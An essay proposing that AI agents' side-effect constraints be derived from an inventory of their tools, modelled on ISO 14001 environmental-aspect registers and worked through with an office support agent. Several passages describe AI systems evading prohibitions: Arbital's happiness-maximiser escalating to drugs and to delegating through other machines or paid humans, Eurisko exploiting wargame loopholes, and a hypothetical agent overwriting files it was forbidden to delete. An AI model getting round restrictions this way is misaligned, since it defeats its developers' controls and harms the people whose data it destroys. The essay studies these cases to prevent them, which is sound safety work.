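# Deriving an AI agent's side-effect constraints from an inventory of its interactions with the world

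## Side effects and two ways of constraining them

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions, usually by calling tools such as email, a database or a command line. The actions that complete the task often change other things as well. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to free fifty gigabytes on a shared drive. The agent deletes large files that nobody has opened for a year and reports that the space is free. The deleted files include the company's only signed copy of a supplier's contract, which the manager never mentioned.

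The loss of the contract is a *side effect*, a change that an agent causes but that is not part of what somebody asked it to bring about. The few hundred lines the agent added to the drive's activity log are also a side effect, though a harmless one. Developers want to prevent losses like that of the contract, but they cannot forbid the agent to touch anything outside its task, since almost any useful action touches something else. They can instead list specific behaviours to forbid, or they can record everything the agent's actions touch and work out from that record which limits the agent needs. The second approach resembles that of a firm that manages its environmental effects by starting from a register of its dealings with its surroundings.

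An *interaction* is one way an agent's action touches a resource, a person or a system, such as deleting a file on the shared drive or sending a message to a supplier. An *impact* is a resulting change in the world, and one interaction can have several. The deletion freed space, destroyed the contract and perhaps broke a link in somebody's spreadsheet. An *inventory* is a written catalogue of an agent's interactions, with an entry for each that lists what it touches and its possible impacts. A *side-effect constraint* is a checkable condition on what the agent does, meant to prevent or limit a side effect. An example is "Move files to an archive and keep them there for ninety days before deleting them", which a program can check against the drive's log. "Be careful with old files" doesn't qualify because nobody can check it.

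### Why side effects occur when the agent does its task well

The lost contract could be the result of a mistake in the request or in the agent's reasoning, but side effects also follow from correct optimisation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the standard example of a robot that has to carry a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its way. Suppose the robot's score depends only on where the box ends up and how long the trip takes. Two trips of equal length then score the same whether or not the vase survives, and if going around the vase takes one second longer, the trip that breaks it scores higher. The robot has made no error. Its designer attached no value to the vase, and when an objective covers only one part of the world, changes to the rest don't affect the score.

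The agent's model of the world leaves things out as well, and Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) emphasise this problem most in their survey of the research, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. They describe a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys the traffic rules, as it did in its developers' tests, but drives through a puddle at full speed and soaks the people on the pavement. Driving fast through puddles is optimal for a car that minimises travel time and whose model doesn't represent soaking pedestrians as bad. They call such cases "negative side effects", meaning undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. This term is narrower than "side effect" because it excludes harmless changes.

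The survey separates this problem from that of giving a system the wrong goal. Self-driving cars in Boston were instructed not to hit obstacles, as their passengers wanted, but they stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. The cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward to startle the birds, which their developers later added. Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why such knowledge is missing at the start. Designers find side effects hard to foresee, people use systems in different settings from those where they were tested, and people differ in what they mind. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and locked onto it, a fault discovered only after the machine had reached homes in Asia.

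Ordinary testing misses many of these effects because they do not stop the agent from finishing its task. A test that checks whether the drive has fifty gigabytes free will still pass. The agent's ability to observe what it did does not help much either. According to the survey, a robot may see the scratch it has left on a wall without knowing that the scratch is unwelcome.

This carries over only partly from robots to agents that run on language models. A language model's training data includes a great deal about contracts and vases, so the agent doesn't need to be told that people value them. But it tends to lack local knowledge, such as that a document is the only copy or that the accounting program reads from a particular folder every night. General competence doesn't supply these facts, so someone has to inspect the agent's environment to find them.

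### Lists of prohibited behaviours

The obvious response to the lost contract is to add a rule against deleting contracts. The developer adds another rule after the next accident, and after a year has a long list of them. There are two well-known arguments against relying on such a list.

The older of the two comes from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended fail-safe defaults, meaning that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. They reasoned that if the designer forgets to grant a permission, a user who can't do his work will complain and she can fix it, but if she forgets a prohibition, the system allows the access and quite possibly nobody notices. A list of prohibited behaviours has this second problem, because the agent may do anything its developer forgot to prohibit, such as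 deleting invoices when the list mentions only contracts.

The other argument concerns agents that search for the best way to reach a goal. It appears in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a site that explained problems in AI alignment. Suppose X scores highest of all an agent's options, but the designers dislike X and add a penalty P to rule it out. The agent then takes the best option that P does not cover. Whatever made X score well will usually make close variants score well too, so the new choice X′ is likely to be the option most similar to X that escapes the penalty. The designers can penalise X′ as well, but each gain in the agent's abilities widens its range of options, and the agent again finds a variant that the penalties do not cover.

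Arbital's example is a system whose goal is human happiness. It starts by telling jokes and doing chores, but as it grows more capable it begins giving people heroin. Its programmers penalise heroin, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, so it considers inventing a new one. When they forbid it to force any psychoactive drug on anyone, it plans to build a separate machine that will, and then to pay humans to do it. The same pattern would be less dramatic on the shared drive. An agent that was forbidden to delete files but under pressure to free space could overwrite them with empty ones, or move them to a temporary folder that the server wipes at midnight.

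According to Arbital, the argument applies only under three conditions. The agent must choose its actions by their consequences, or by some other search that can land on a neighbour of the forbidden option. The designers must be unable to define exactly what they value. The domain must be so rich that nobody can describe all the neighbours. Noughts and crosses is not rich in this sense, because anyone can go through all nine squares, and if the centre square is banned, no other square does nearly the same job.

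Arbital also gives the example of people who obey the letter of a law but evade its purpose. An old example from AI is Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program, which designed fleets for a naval wargame. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* quotes Lenat's account of it. The rules required each fleet to keep some tonnage out of battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, so that damaged ships could swap places with fresh ones. The tournament's directors slowed the swap down, but by Lenat's account their changes opened more loopholes than they closed. Eurisko exploited one of the new loopholes with a ship that sank itself when damaged to keep the fleet agile.

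People disagree about whether an agent that understands ordinary language would behave like this. The LessWrong post imagines a cleaning robot whose owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and after each new ban it breaks a vase of another colour. The post proposes that the robot should learn what the bans have in common. One reader found even the premise odd, because a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase does not conclude that he may break the others. A more technical argument for the same optimism is that learning systems generalise well because they favour simple rules. Another reader replied that this helps only where the rule the designer wants is also the simplest one that fits the examples. Under the Arbital article, a commenter argued that nobody sensible would build a system that maximises a crude goal minus a few ad hoc penalties,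 so the difficulty is more an objection to that design than a prediction about real systems.

These objections seem right about vases. A present-day agent that reads "do not delete files" will seldom take that as permission to overwrite them. The objections are weaker where the agent cannot tell what a rule is for, or where its training has rewarded it mainly for getting things done. OpenAI evidently sees a risk to guard against. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the latest edition of the company's public description of how its models should behave has a new note saying that a model should not get around restrictions by delegation or indirect action. The separate machine and the paid humans in Arbital's story are examples of this.

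Prohibitions are still useful. A rule against sending email outside the company takes one line, needs no study of the agent's surroundings, and leaves little doubt about whether the agent broke it. The law imposes other prohibitions regardless of what an inventory shows. A hospital, for example, cannot decide that leaking patients' records is a minor matter. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses prohibitions in this way. Its "root" rules, which neither developers nor users can override, are mostly prohibitions on things like catastrophic risks, physical harm to people and breaches of the law. A short list of prohibitions works well for acts that are wrong in any deployment, but it is not a reliable way to prevent the ordinary damage an agent can do in routine office work.

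### Deriving constraints from an inventory

Another approach starts from the fact that a ban is reliable when someone can go through all the options, as in noughts and crosses. An office agent could do too many harmful things to list, but its tools can be listed. It may have a dozen, each with a few parameters, running under an account with definite permissions. Apart from what the agent tells its user, every change it makes begins with a call to one of these tools. A developer can therefore list the channels, work out what each one touches and what could follow, decide which entries matter, and write constraints for those.

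In the shared drive example, one entry in the inventory would record that the agent can delete files, that the files belong to every department, and that a deletion can destroy the only copy of a file. The ninety-day archive follows from that entry, and it would have saved the contract even though nobody had contracts in mind. Overwriting and moving files would also have entries, because the agent has tools for both, so the developer would find the two evasions before the agent did. The inventory is promising because a developer can list an agent's channels of action even without being able to list everything it might do wrong.

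Arbital reaches a similar conclusion, recommending that AI systems work within categories that somebody has actively approved, rather than do anything that isn't blacklisted. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a related technical approach by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in which the agent's model includes uncertainty about which features of its surroundings the user would mind it changing. The agent first looks for a plan that changes none of the uncertain features. Somebody must supply the list of features before it can do this, and for an agent with tools, an inventory provides that list.

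Entries in an inventory vary widely in how much they cover. A calendar tool does a handful of things, but a command line, also a single entry, does nearly anything the account's permissions allow, so that one channel can have too many possible effects for a list of prohibitions to cover. Knowing that the agent can send email also tells a developer little about what the recipients will do next. Saisubramanian and colleagues hold that designers cannot feasibly anticipate every negative side effect, and an inventory gives no reason to doubt this. Developers may be able to finish a list of channels, but they still have to judge the effects of each one.

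Deriving an agent's constraints from an inventory of its interactions is a proposal, not an established method. The idea of turning an inventory into a set of controls comes from environmental management, refusing by default comes from computer security, and the account of side effects comes from AI safety research. AI safety researchers have mostly worked without an inventory, instead penalising the agent according to some general measure of how much it changes the world.

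### Side effects in OpenAI's Model Spec

Laboratories, meanwhile, mostly put the matter to their models in words. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec has a passage headed "Control and communicate side effects", in which OpenAI tells the model to minimise side effects, irreversible ones above all, and to keep each action in proportion to its objective. The model should tailor its actions narrowly to the task. It should also avoid "bad surprises", which are lasting bad outcomes that the user may not have meant to allow. OpenAI's examples of side effects are these:

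- spending money
- sending emails
- deleting files on the user's computer
- modifying external documents
- making tool requests that contain sensitive user data
- expanding permissions
- delegating to another agent
- generating text at all, since that takes the user's time and money

This list is close to a first draft of an inventory, because most of its items are channels of action rather than misdeeds. The item on tool requests is useful because even fetching a web page can disclose information. In one of OpenAI's cases, the page's address would contain the user's social security number and income, so fetching it would disclose both. Because OpenAI wrote the list for every deployment, it cannot specify whose files a particular agent can reach or whether anybody keeps a backup.

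The list comes with advice that the model should prefer steps it can easily reverse to steps the user would have to undo. Before an irreversible step, it can back up the current state or do a dry run. For example, when a user asks the model to clean up old promotional email, OpenAI's approved response offers to archive the messages instead of deleting them, and to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any.

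OpenAI also wants the user and model to agree on a "scope of autonomy" that specifies which side effects are acceptable and when the model must stop and ask. It recommends recording this agreement in a semi-structured form, with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce it. These fields are much closer to side-effect constraints than a general instruction to minimise side effects. But OpenAI warns against making the scope too narrow, because users who must confirm every trivial step get into the habit of approving everything.

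On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new edition of the Model Spec, organised around five values. One of them, harm minimisation, includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Which consequences are foreseeable depends on who has examined the system, and a model that uses a company's shared drive for the first time can foresee less than the people who run it. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it made the change because models now need good judgement in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address.

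The new edition also moves the control of side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he relays an assessment from Opus, an AI model, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. The one rule that stays at the root level requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless somebody explicitly instructs it otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI justified this rule on the grounds that consistent behaviour across training, testing and use lets it measure safety properly. An agent that deletes freely whenever it suspects a test would make the test results unreliable, and it would eventually mistake a real drive for a simulated one. Mowshowitz thinks it strange to single out side effects, since the direct effects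 of an action are surely just as real.

All of this describes intended behaviour. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and adds that only use will show how closely they follow it.

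## How environmental management gets from an inventory to controls

Firms already have a routine for turning an inventory of their interactions with the environment into controls. Its best-known version is ISO 14001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that sets requirements for an environmental management system, the part of a firm's management that handles its effects on the environment. More than half a million organisations use the standard, according to *ISO 14001:2026*, a guide from the British standards body BSI. ISO published the current edition on 15 April 2026, and certified firms have until May 2029 to move to it. DNV, which certifies such systems, describes the changes as quite moderate, since ISO mainly wanted to clarify existing requirements. Studies of firms that used earlier editions are therefore still relevant.

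An interaction corresponds to what the standard calls an *environmental aspect*. ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2026), the final draft of the new edition, defines an aspect as an element of an organisation's activities, products or services "that interacts or can interact with the environment". A fuel tank that has never leaked counts because it could leak. An *environmental impact* is any change to the environment, good or bad, that results wholly or partly from an aspect, so a firm cannot drop an impact from its list just because other firms contributed to it.

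### The procedure

1. The firm sets the scope of its system, meaning the sites, units and activities that the system covers. Everything it does inside that boundary then has to go in.
2. It lists its activities, products and services. Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department's *Identification of Environmental Aspects and Significance Evaluation*, a template for firms to fill in, has them consult workflows, design reports, site inspections, complaints and old monitoring records.
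3. It looks for the aspects of each activity under normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. Abnormal conditions include start-up, shutdown, maintenance and breakdowns, as Advisera's *ISO 14001:2015 vs. ISO 14001:2026* explains. The new edition makes the search for potential emergencies a requirement of its own, according to LRQA's *ISO 14001:2026*, a certification body's guide.
4. It names the impacts of each aspect. The Hong Kong template has headings for this, such as waste, air emissions, water pollution, noise and land contamination.
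5. It decides which aspects are significant, using criteria it has already set down. An aspect is significant if it has, or can have, at least one significant impact.
6. It gives each significant aspect a control, an objective for improvement, or both, and monitors the results. RELX's *Environmental management*, a practice note for lawyers on the 2015 edition, adds that the firm must choose indicators, run internal audits and put the findings before its senior managers.
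7. It reviews the inventory when something changes. The 2026 edition has a new clause on planning changes. ASCO's *Environmental Aspects and Impacts* (2021), the working procedure of a logistics company, requires a review at least once a year and whenever a new activity begins.

Firms usually call the resulting inventory a register of aspects. In the Hong Kong template, each entry records the activity, the aspect, its expected impacts, its scores and, if the aspect is significant, its control.

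### One entry, from activity to control

Suppose a joinery workshop keeps diesel for its forklift in a small outdoor tank, and its manager follows the Hong Kong template. The activity is refuelling the forklift, and the aspect is the storage and handling of diesel. People often get this first step wrong by writing down a piece of equipment, a whole area of work or an impact. Lewandowska, Matuszak-Flejszman and colleagues (2011), in *Environmental life cycle assessment (LCA) as a tool for identification and assessment*, found entries such as "heating of rooms" in real registers, which covers at least three aspects: fuel use, air emissions and waste.

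The manager then goes through the three kinds of conditions:

| Condition | What can happen | Impact | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: someone refuels the truck | Diesel drips from the nozzle | Polluted ground beside the tank | Refuel only on the concrete pad, with a drip tray |
| Abnormal: a tanker delivers diesel | The driver overfills the tank | Diesel runs into the yard drain and reaches a stream | A member of staff watches the gauge, with a cover over the drain |
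| Emergency: the truck hits the tank | The whole contents escape | Polluted soil and a polluted stream | A steel barrier, and a basin around the tank that can hold all the diesel |

The manager decides whether the aspect is significant by applying the template's four criteria in order. The first is whether law or a contract regulates the aspect. If the tank is too small to be covered by the local rules on fuel storage, the aspect scores 0. The second is whether the aspect could have severe environmental consequences, including in an emergency. It could, so it scores 1. A single 1 makes an aspect significant, so the manager enters dashes for the other two criteria, which cover the use of materials and corporate concerns such as past complaints.

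The workshop must now set an operating procedure or an objective for this aspect. It adopts the controls in the table and aims to replace the truck with an electric one within two years. Each week, someone compares the tank's gauge reading with the fuel bought and used, because an unexplained fall suggests a leak. The workshop would have to review the entry if it added a second truck or planned to move the tank closer to the stream.

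The template has rules for every step except choosing the control, for which it has only a box to fill in. RELX notes that ISO leaves this choice open because no single solution suits every organisation. The register shows that an overfilled tank needs a control, but someone who knows about tanks has to think of a basin. Likewise, an entry on file deletion by an agent would show that the shared drive needs some protection against losing a file's only copy, but someone who knows about drives would have to think of the ninety-day archive.

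### What the procedure leaves to the firm

ISO 14001 sets no limit on how much a firm may emit, waste or use. ISO acknowledges that two organisations with similar activities can both conform even if their commitments, technologies and performance goals differ. ISO says the new edition makes performance rather than process the defining measure, but each firm still chooses its own performance goals.

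*Do standardised environmental management systems lead to reduced environmental impacts?*, a thesis that draws largely on interviews with environmental auditors and managers, concludes that a certified system doesn't guarantee lower impacts. Many companies have surely achieved important reductions with one, according to the thesis, but a company can also obtain its certificate without improving very much. A developer who borrows the procedure for an AI agent has no guarantee of lower impacts either. The procedure will show that the agent can destroy the only copy of a document, but not how bad that is or how much inconvenience is worth accepting to prevent it. The developer has to get those values from the people who own the files, from company policy and from the law.

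Alongside its register of aspects, a firm keeps a record of its *compliance obligations*. These are legal requirements and other commitments that it must meet or has chosen to meet, such as contracts, industry codes and agreements with local groups. The Hong Kong template puts them in a separate register, and ASCO numbers its aspects so that staff can cross-reference them with its legal register. An obligation therefore applies whatever score an aspect receives. For example, one Polish manufacturer studied by Lewandowska and colleagues gives an aspect only one point if a regulation covers it and the firm complies, and an aspect needs three points to be significant. An aspect with only that point would be insignificant, but the firm would still have to obey the regulation.

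A developer can copy this arrangement by listing prohibitions, such as the one on leaking patients' records, in a separate register. The inventory can help enforce them because it shows which tools the agent could use to violate each one.

The other large choice is the system's scope. A firm must consider the aspects it can control and those it can only influence, over the *life cycle* of its products and services, from raw materials to final disposal. This is partly to stop firms from improving their own figures by shifting impacts to suppliers or customers. The 2026 edition widens the relevant clause from "outsourced processes" to everything outsiders provide, including products and services.

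Organizations draw the boundary differently. ASCO counts its own operations as under its control, and the activities of its suppliers and of tenants on its bases as things it can influence. It counts its customers' activities as neither. The Hong Kong template includes customers' use of a product wherever that is reasonably practicable. For an office agent, the company would control the tools and permissions. It might have influence over a supplier's automated system that receives the agent's messages, because it can agree with the supplier on a message format or a limit on orders. What the supplier's own customers do afterwards could reasonably go in either category or neither, and the developer should write down which.

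### Whether two people would write the same inventory

A register is a poor basis for controls if its contents depend mainly on who wrote it. The evidence on this is discouraging. Zobel and Burman (2004), in *Factors of importance in identification and assessment of environmental aspects*, used quantitative and qualitative data from 46 Swedish organisations with certified or registered systems. They identified six areas that needed improvement:

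- how organisations define an aspect
- how they update their aspects
- how they group them
- how they keep business considerations out of the assessment
- whether employees and outside parties take part
- how competent the people doing the work are

The first of these affects all the later steps, since people who disagree about what counts as an entry cannot produce matching lists.

Zobel, Almroth and colleagues (2002) came closer to a direct test in *Identification and assessment of environmental aspects in an EMS context*, a survey inside the forest-products company Stora Enso. They examined whether the company's process was reproducible and found it inadequate. A related thesis, *Environmental policy deployment in an environmental management system context*, covers 14 of the company's Swedish business units and reports "great problems with subjectivity". Because these units belonged to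 one company, differences between corporate cultures are unlikely to explain the result. Astrand, Zackrisson and Bengtsson remark in *Methods determining significant environmental aspects* that there are also almost as many methods as certified companies, and that hardly any of the methods are publicly documented.

Lewandowska and colleagues collected 36 registers, 20 from Poland and 16 from Germany. The shortest listed 8 aspects and the longest 97, and the share that organisations rated significant ranged from 5% to 77%. Much of this variation reflects real differences between, say, a school and a power company. But the Polish group included two mining and quarrying organisations, one of which listed 10 aspects and rated four significant, while the other listed 97 and rated nine significant. The two may have differed in size, but probably not enough to explain a list almost ten times as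 long.

Their study also shows how a single judgement can decide the outcome. The Polish manufacturer scores legal requirements from 0 to 3, the interest of outside parties from 0 to 2 and severity from 0 to 2. An aspect is significant if it reaches three points in total or two on any one criterion. The joinery's diesel tank would score 0 on the first two. One manager might call diesel hazardous and give it 2 for severity, which makes it significant. Another might judge it probably harmless unless a lot escapes and give it 1, which leaves the tank without a control.

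The Polish registers were also biased towards outputs such as waste and emissions, which made up 74% of their entries on average, while the German registers were more balanced. Some firms listed used fluorescent lamps as waste but had no entry for the new lamps that replaced them. Lewandowska and colleagues suggest that firms concentrate on outputs because the law regulates them, they are easier to manage and their harm is easier to see. A developer could make a similar mistake by listing the files an agent changes and the messages it sends, but not the data it reads. Yet reading a web page can disclose a social security number, as in OpenAI's example.

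### Whether the predictions come true

An entry also contains a prediction that a given aspect can have a given impact. People rarely check registers systematically against what happens, but they do check the predictions in environmental statements. The developer of a large project often has to predict its effects in such a statement before authorities approve it, and researchers can return later to see what happened.

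Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, used site visits, interviews and documents to try to check 865 predictions from 28 British projects against what happened. They could check only 488, of which 383 (79%) were accurate or nearly so and 105 were inaccurate. They could not check the other 377, mainly because data was missing, the prediction was vague or not enough time had passed. The projects had only six impacts that nobody had predicted.

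The low number of surprises is the best evidence that a careful list can be nearly complete. EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, a summary by the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, likewise reports that assessors seldom miss an impact altogether but often over- or underestimate its size. There may have been more than six surprises, because nobody is likely to be monitoring an impact that nobody expected. The 79% also excludes predictions that could not be checked. Counting those, Wood and colleagues confirmed about 44% of everything the statements predicted.

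This is a reason to write entries in an agent's inventory that someone could later show to be false. "May affect file availability" is too vague to test, like the 377, but a developer can test "Can delete a file that has no other copy on the drive or in the backup" in an afternoon.

### What falls outside the boundary

Even a reliable inventory leaves things out, and researchers have estimated how much. The estimates come from *life-cycle inventories*, which add up the resources and pollution behind a product. To make a bottle, a factory needs electricity and plastic, the plastic plant needs oil and machinery, and the machinery needs steel. An analyst who traces these chains by hand has to stop somewhere, and the part left out is the *truncation error*. Lenzen (2000), in *Errors in Conventional and Input-Output-based Life-Cycle Inventories*, estimated it to be on the order of 50% in some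 cases.

He could estimate the missing part because national statistics record what each industry buys from every other. Let the matrix *A* hold these purchases per dollar of output, and let *y* be the order for the final product. The suppliers must produce *Ay* to fill the order, their own suppliers must produce *A*²*y*, and so on. Total production is therefore

*y* + *Ay* + *A*²*y* + *A*³*y* + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*y*,

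where *I* is the identity matrix. Multiplying this total by each industry's energy use or pollution per dollar gives the complete inventory. An analyst who stops after the second stage of suppliers keeps the first three terms and loses all the others.

A simplified case with one industry shows how slowly an analysis approaches the full total as it adds suppliers. If each dollar of output requires 70 cents of inputs, the product itself accounts for 30% of the total. Adding the direct suppliers raises this to 51%, and adding their suppliers raises it to 66%. Real figures for Australian industries are similar. In Lenzen's chapter *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI*, an analysis that goes two stages back covers about 10,000 chains of inputs but captures only 50–80% of the energy. Electricity generation is an exception, where the analysis is acceptably complete after about 100 direct suppliers.

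Truncation is worse than an ordinary measurement error because it always goes in the same direction, so the errors from missing stages never cancel. Individual entries in the industry tables may be wrong by 20–80%, but these errors are random and partly cancel, so the totals are wrong by only about 10–20%. The missing stages also differ between products, so a comparison of a plastic bottle with a glass one can be unfair even if the analyst cuts both chains at the same stage.

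The size of the error is open to dispute. Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018), in *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input-Output Analysis*, point out that most estimates compare an inventory with an artificially constructed complete system, so the result depends partly on how the researcher constructs that system. Adding industry tables to an inventory introduces other errors, because the tables lump different producers together. In 2017 Yang and colleagues questioned whether the combined method is more accurate. A reply, *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results*, used a more realistic model economy and found that truncation was the larger error.

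Lenzen's percentages describe supply chains and do not carry over to software, where the chains that matter mostly run forwards from the agent's action. For example, an agent might change a customer's address in a database, triggering an order to a warehouse, whose system then sends a parcel to the wrong town. An inventory that stops at the database will understate the consequences, even if it lists more database fields. The developer also has no equivalent of national statistics from which to estimate the missing part. Effects that build up across many firms, or that spread through prices, are even harder to see from one firm's register.

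### Where a factory differs from an agent

The joinery's truck refuels from the same tank every week, so a manager can watch it happen, write it down and expect the entry to be right next year. But an agent puts together a new series of actions for almost every request. Firms reopen their registers when they introduce a new or modified activity, and a developer who applied that rule literally to an agent's tasks would never finish the review.

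The obvious remedy is to write entries for tools and permissions, which change much less often than tasks, but some of these entries become very broad. An entry for the command line, for example, is about as broad as an entry for "machinery" in a factory's register.

Environmental managers face a milder version of this problem with emergencies. Lewandowska (2011), in *Environmental life cycle assessment as a tool for identification and assessment*, observes that emergencies don't recur the way normal operations do, so past data may be of little use. Estimating the emissions from a fire, for example, would require knowing what had burned. She still wants emergencies in the register, even without numbers, because a firm that leaves them out may miss its most important environmental problems. Many of an agent's less usual tasks are more like a fire than the weekly refuelling, so a developer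 should expect their entries to lack reliable frequencies.

Environmental controls, such as a basin for diesel spills, have to withstand corrosion, accidents and careless or hurried staff, but the process they control doesn't look for a way around them. An AI agent may look for one to reach its goal, so the developer has to check whether the agent could use its other tools to bypass each control. ISO 14001 has no real counterpart to this step.

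An inventory of a physical process is also easier to check than an agent's, because matter doesn't disappear. An analyst can compare what enters a factory with what leaves it, and a gap means the inventory is missing an entry. Lewandowska recommends this balance as a check on completeness, and the joinery's weekly comparison of fuel bought and used is a small example. The check doesn't work for information. When an agent copies a customer list into an email, the original stays where it was, so nothing appears to be missing.

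The developer has some advantages over the factory manager in identifying side effects. Software can record every tool call an agent makes, whereas nobody logs every drop of diesel in a factory. The developer can also run the agent on a copy of the shared drive to see what it destroys, but the factory manager can't safely spill diesel to find out where it goes.

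## Listing what an agent touches

Suppose a company that sells coffee machines online gives its support desk an office agent. This hypothetical case is the running example from here on. The agent has seven tools, which let it list the events in a colleague's calendar, update an event, send email, read a support ticket (the record of one customer's problem), comment on a ticket, issue a refund and run commands on the company's database. The company has 140 staff, and its mail provider limits it to 2,000 email recipients a day.

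### Setting the boundary

The developer starts by listing the agent's tools, the accounts behind them, the credentials those accounts use and the people the agent can reach. A list of tools alone would be misleading, because the account's permissions determine what a call can do. For example, a company might add a database tool so that its agent can look up orders, but the tool logs in with a password that also lets it change prices and delete customer records. The inventory should include both of those actions, even if nobody plans to ask the agent for them.

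The harness, the software that passes the model's calls to the tools, also belongs inside the boundary. It may retry a call that gets no reply, and the retry isn't visible to the model. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a paper on duplicated actions by agents, points out that if the first call worked and only the reply was lost, the retry repeats the action.

It is harder to decide which effects on people belong in the inventory. The developer counts the arrival of an email in a customer's inbox as an interaction, excludes whatever the customer does next, and records that decision. If staff can connect more tools to the agent, the inventory covers only the tools the developer examined.

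### What counts as one entry

A workable entry combines a tool, a kind of argument and a target, such as "send email, to a mailing list, all staff". One entry per tool would be too coarse, since "send email" covers actions as different as a reply to one customer and an announcement to all 140 staff. There are endlessly many possible emails, so one entry per possible call would be far too fine.

The target needs its own entry in the inventory because a call's arguments don't always show whom it affects. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) graded the severity of agents' actions in a simulated office with 24 tools, 10 of which could change something. The tool alone determined whether an action was reversible and whether it gave somebody new access, but not whether it reached anyone besides the user. For sending email or creating an event, the recipients in the call showed this.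 Some other tools name an event only by its identifier, so the grading program had to look up the event. A call that moves an event to Tuesday, for example, looks the same whether it affects one person or forty.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) offers a compact notation for this. Each tool in its simulated office, built for training small language models, has a *footprint*, the set of resources that a call reads and writes. A footprint is a pattern with gaps for the arguments. For example, updating an event reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, while searching the calendar reads `event:*`, meaning every event. An argument that is still unknown when someone analyses the call becomes a wildcard, so a developer who can't tell which events an agent will move must assume that it could move any of them.

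The developer still has to decide how finely to divide the arguments. A reasonable rule is to split an entry whenever its two halves would need different answers to any of the questions below. For example, refunds of €20 and €25 can share an entry, but ticket comments need two because the tool has a switch that makes a comment visible to the customer. Two developers could still disagree about a split, as managers do about environmental aspects, but they could check whether the two halves need different answers.

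### What to record in each entry

Each entry records what the call reads, what it writes, who can notice it, what it uses up, and what happens if it fails or the agent repeats it.

The first two questions give the footprint. The third covers the people the action interrupts and those who might catch a mistake. An error in a field nobody looks at can stay there for months. The fourth covers money, storage, quotas, computing capacity and people's time.

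The last question depends mostly on whether a call is *idempotent*, meaning that making it twice with the same arguments has the same effect as making it once. Moving an event to Tuesday at ten is idempotent, but sending an email isn't. Kovalenko and Redchych note that idempotence is independent of how serious an action is. Cancelling an order is idempotent, yet they class it among the changes that nobody can undo.

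Repeated writes are common enough to need their own column in the inventory. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a finding by Li that leading agents repeated a write in 56–74% of the episodes in which the first attempt was still under way or the request had arrived twice. A known remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label on the request that lets the receiving system recognise and ignore a repeat. According to Li, such keys cut the repetition to a seventh. But the tool has to accept them, and only two of the eleven non-idempotent ways of writing tested in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* did. The paper suggests that many real services do no better.

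An entry should also record how the agent can check whether a failed call took effect. In the same paper, a status check that couldn't show delayed or unfinished operations was worse than no check, because agents trusted it instead of referring the problem to someone.

### The office agent's inventory

Here are ten of the office agent's entries. The full inventory would also have more routine ones, such as internal comments on tickets.

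| Entry | Reads | Writes | Who can notice | Uses up | On failure or repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List events: a colleague's calendar | Titles, times and guests, including private appointments | A line in the access log | Nobody, unless someone checks the log | Calendar requests allowed per hour | Safe to repeat; after a failure the agent may take the day to be free |
| 2. Update event: new time, staff only | The event | The event in every guest's calendar | All guests, by notification | Guests' attention | A repeat leaves the same time but may notify everyone again |
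| 3. Update event: add an outside guest | The event and its notes | The guest list; a copy in the guest's mailbox | The new guest and the other guests | Guests' attention | Removing the guest doesn't remove the copy |
| 4. Send email: one customer | The address and any data the agent includes | The customer's mailbox; the sent folder | The customer | 1 of the day's 2,000 recipients | A repeat sends a second copy |
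| 5. Send email: all-staff list | The list and any data the agent includes | 140 mailboxes | All staff | 140 of the day's 2,000 recipients; everyone's attention | A repeat interrupts everyone again |
| 6. Read ticket: not yet opened | The customer's name, address and complaint | The ticket's status, now "opened" | The colleague on duty, if they miss it in the queue | Nothing much | If the agent stops here, perhaps nobody picks the ticket up |
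| 7. Comment on ticket: visible to the customer | The ticket | The comment; an email; the ticket's deadline, now paused | The customer and the assigned colleague | 1 of the day's 2,000 recipients | A repeat posts and emails twice |
| 8. Issue refund: a paid order | The order and its payment | The refund record; the customer's bank balance | The customer; the accountant at month's end | Money from the refund budget | After a time-out, the agent can't tell whether it paid; a repeat may pay twice |
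| 9. Run database command: read the orders table | Orders, with names and addresses | The query log | Shoppers, if the website slows down | Database capacity | A slow query may keep running after the agent gives up |
| 10. Run database command: anything else | Any table the account can read | Any table the account can change | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The easiest entries to forget are those where the agent changes no data anyone cares about. Listing events (entry 1) changes only a log, but it may show the agent that a colleague has a hospital appointment next week. The agent could then repeat this when explaining to someone else why a meeting has to move.

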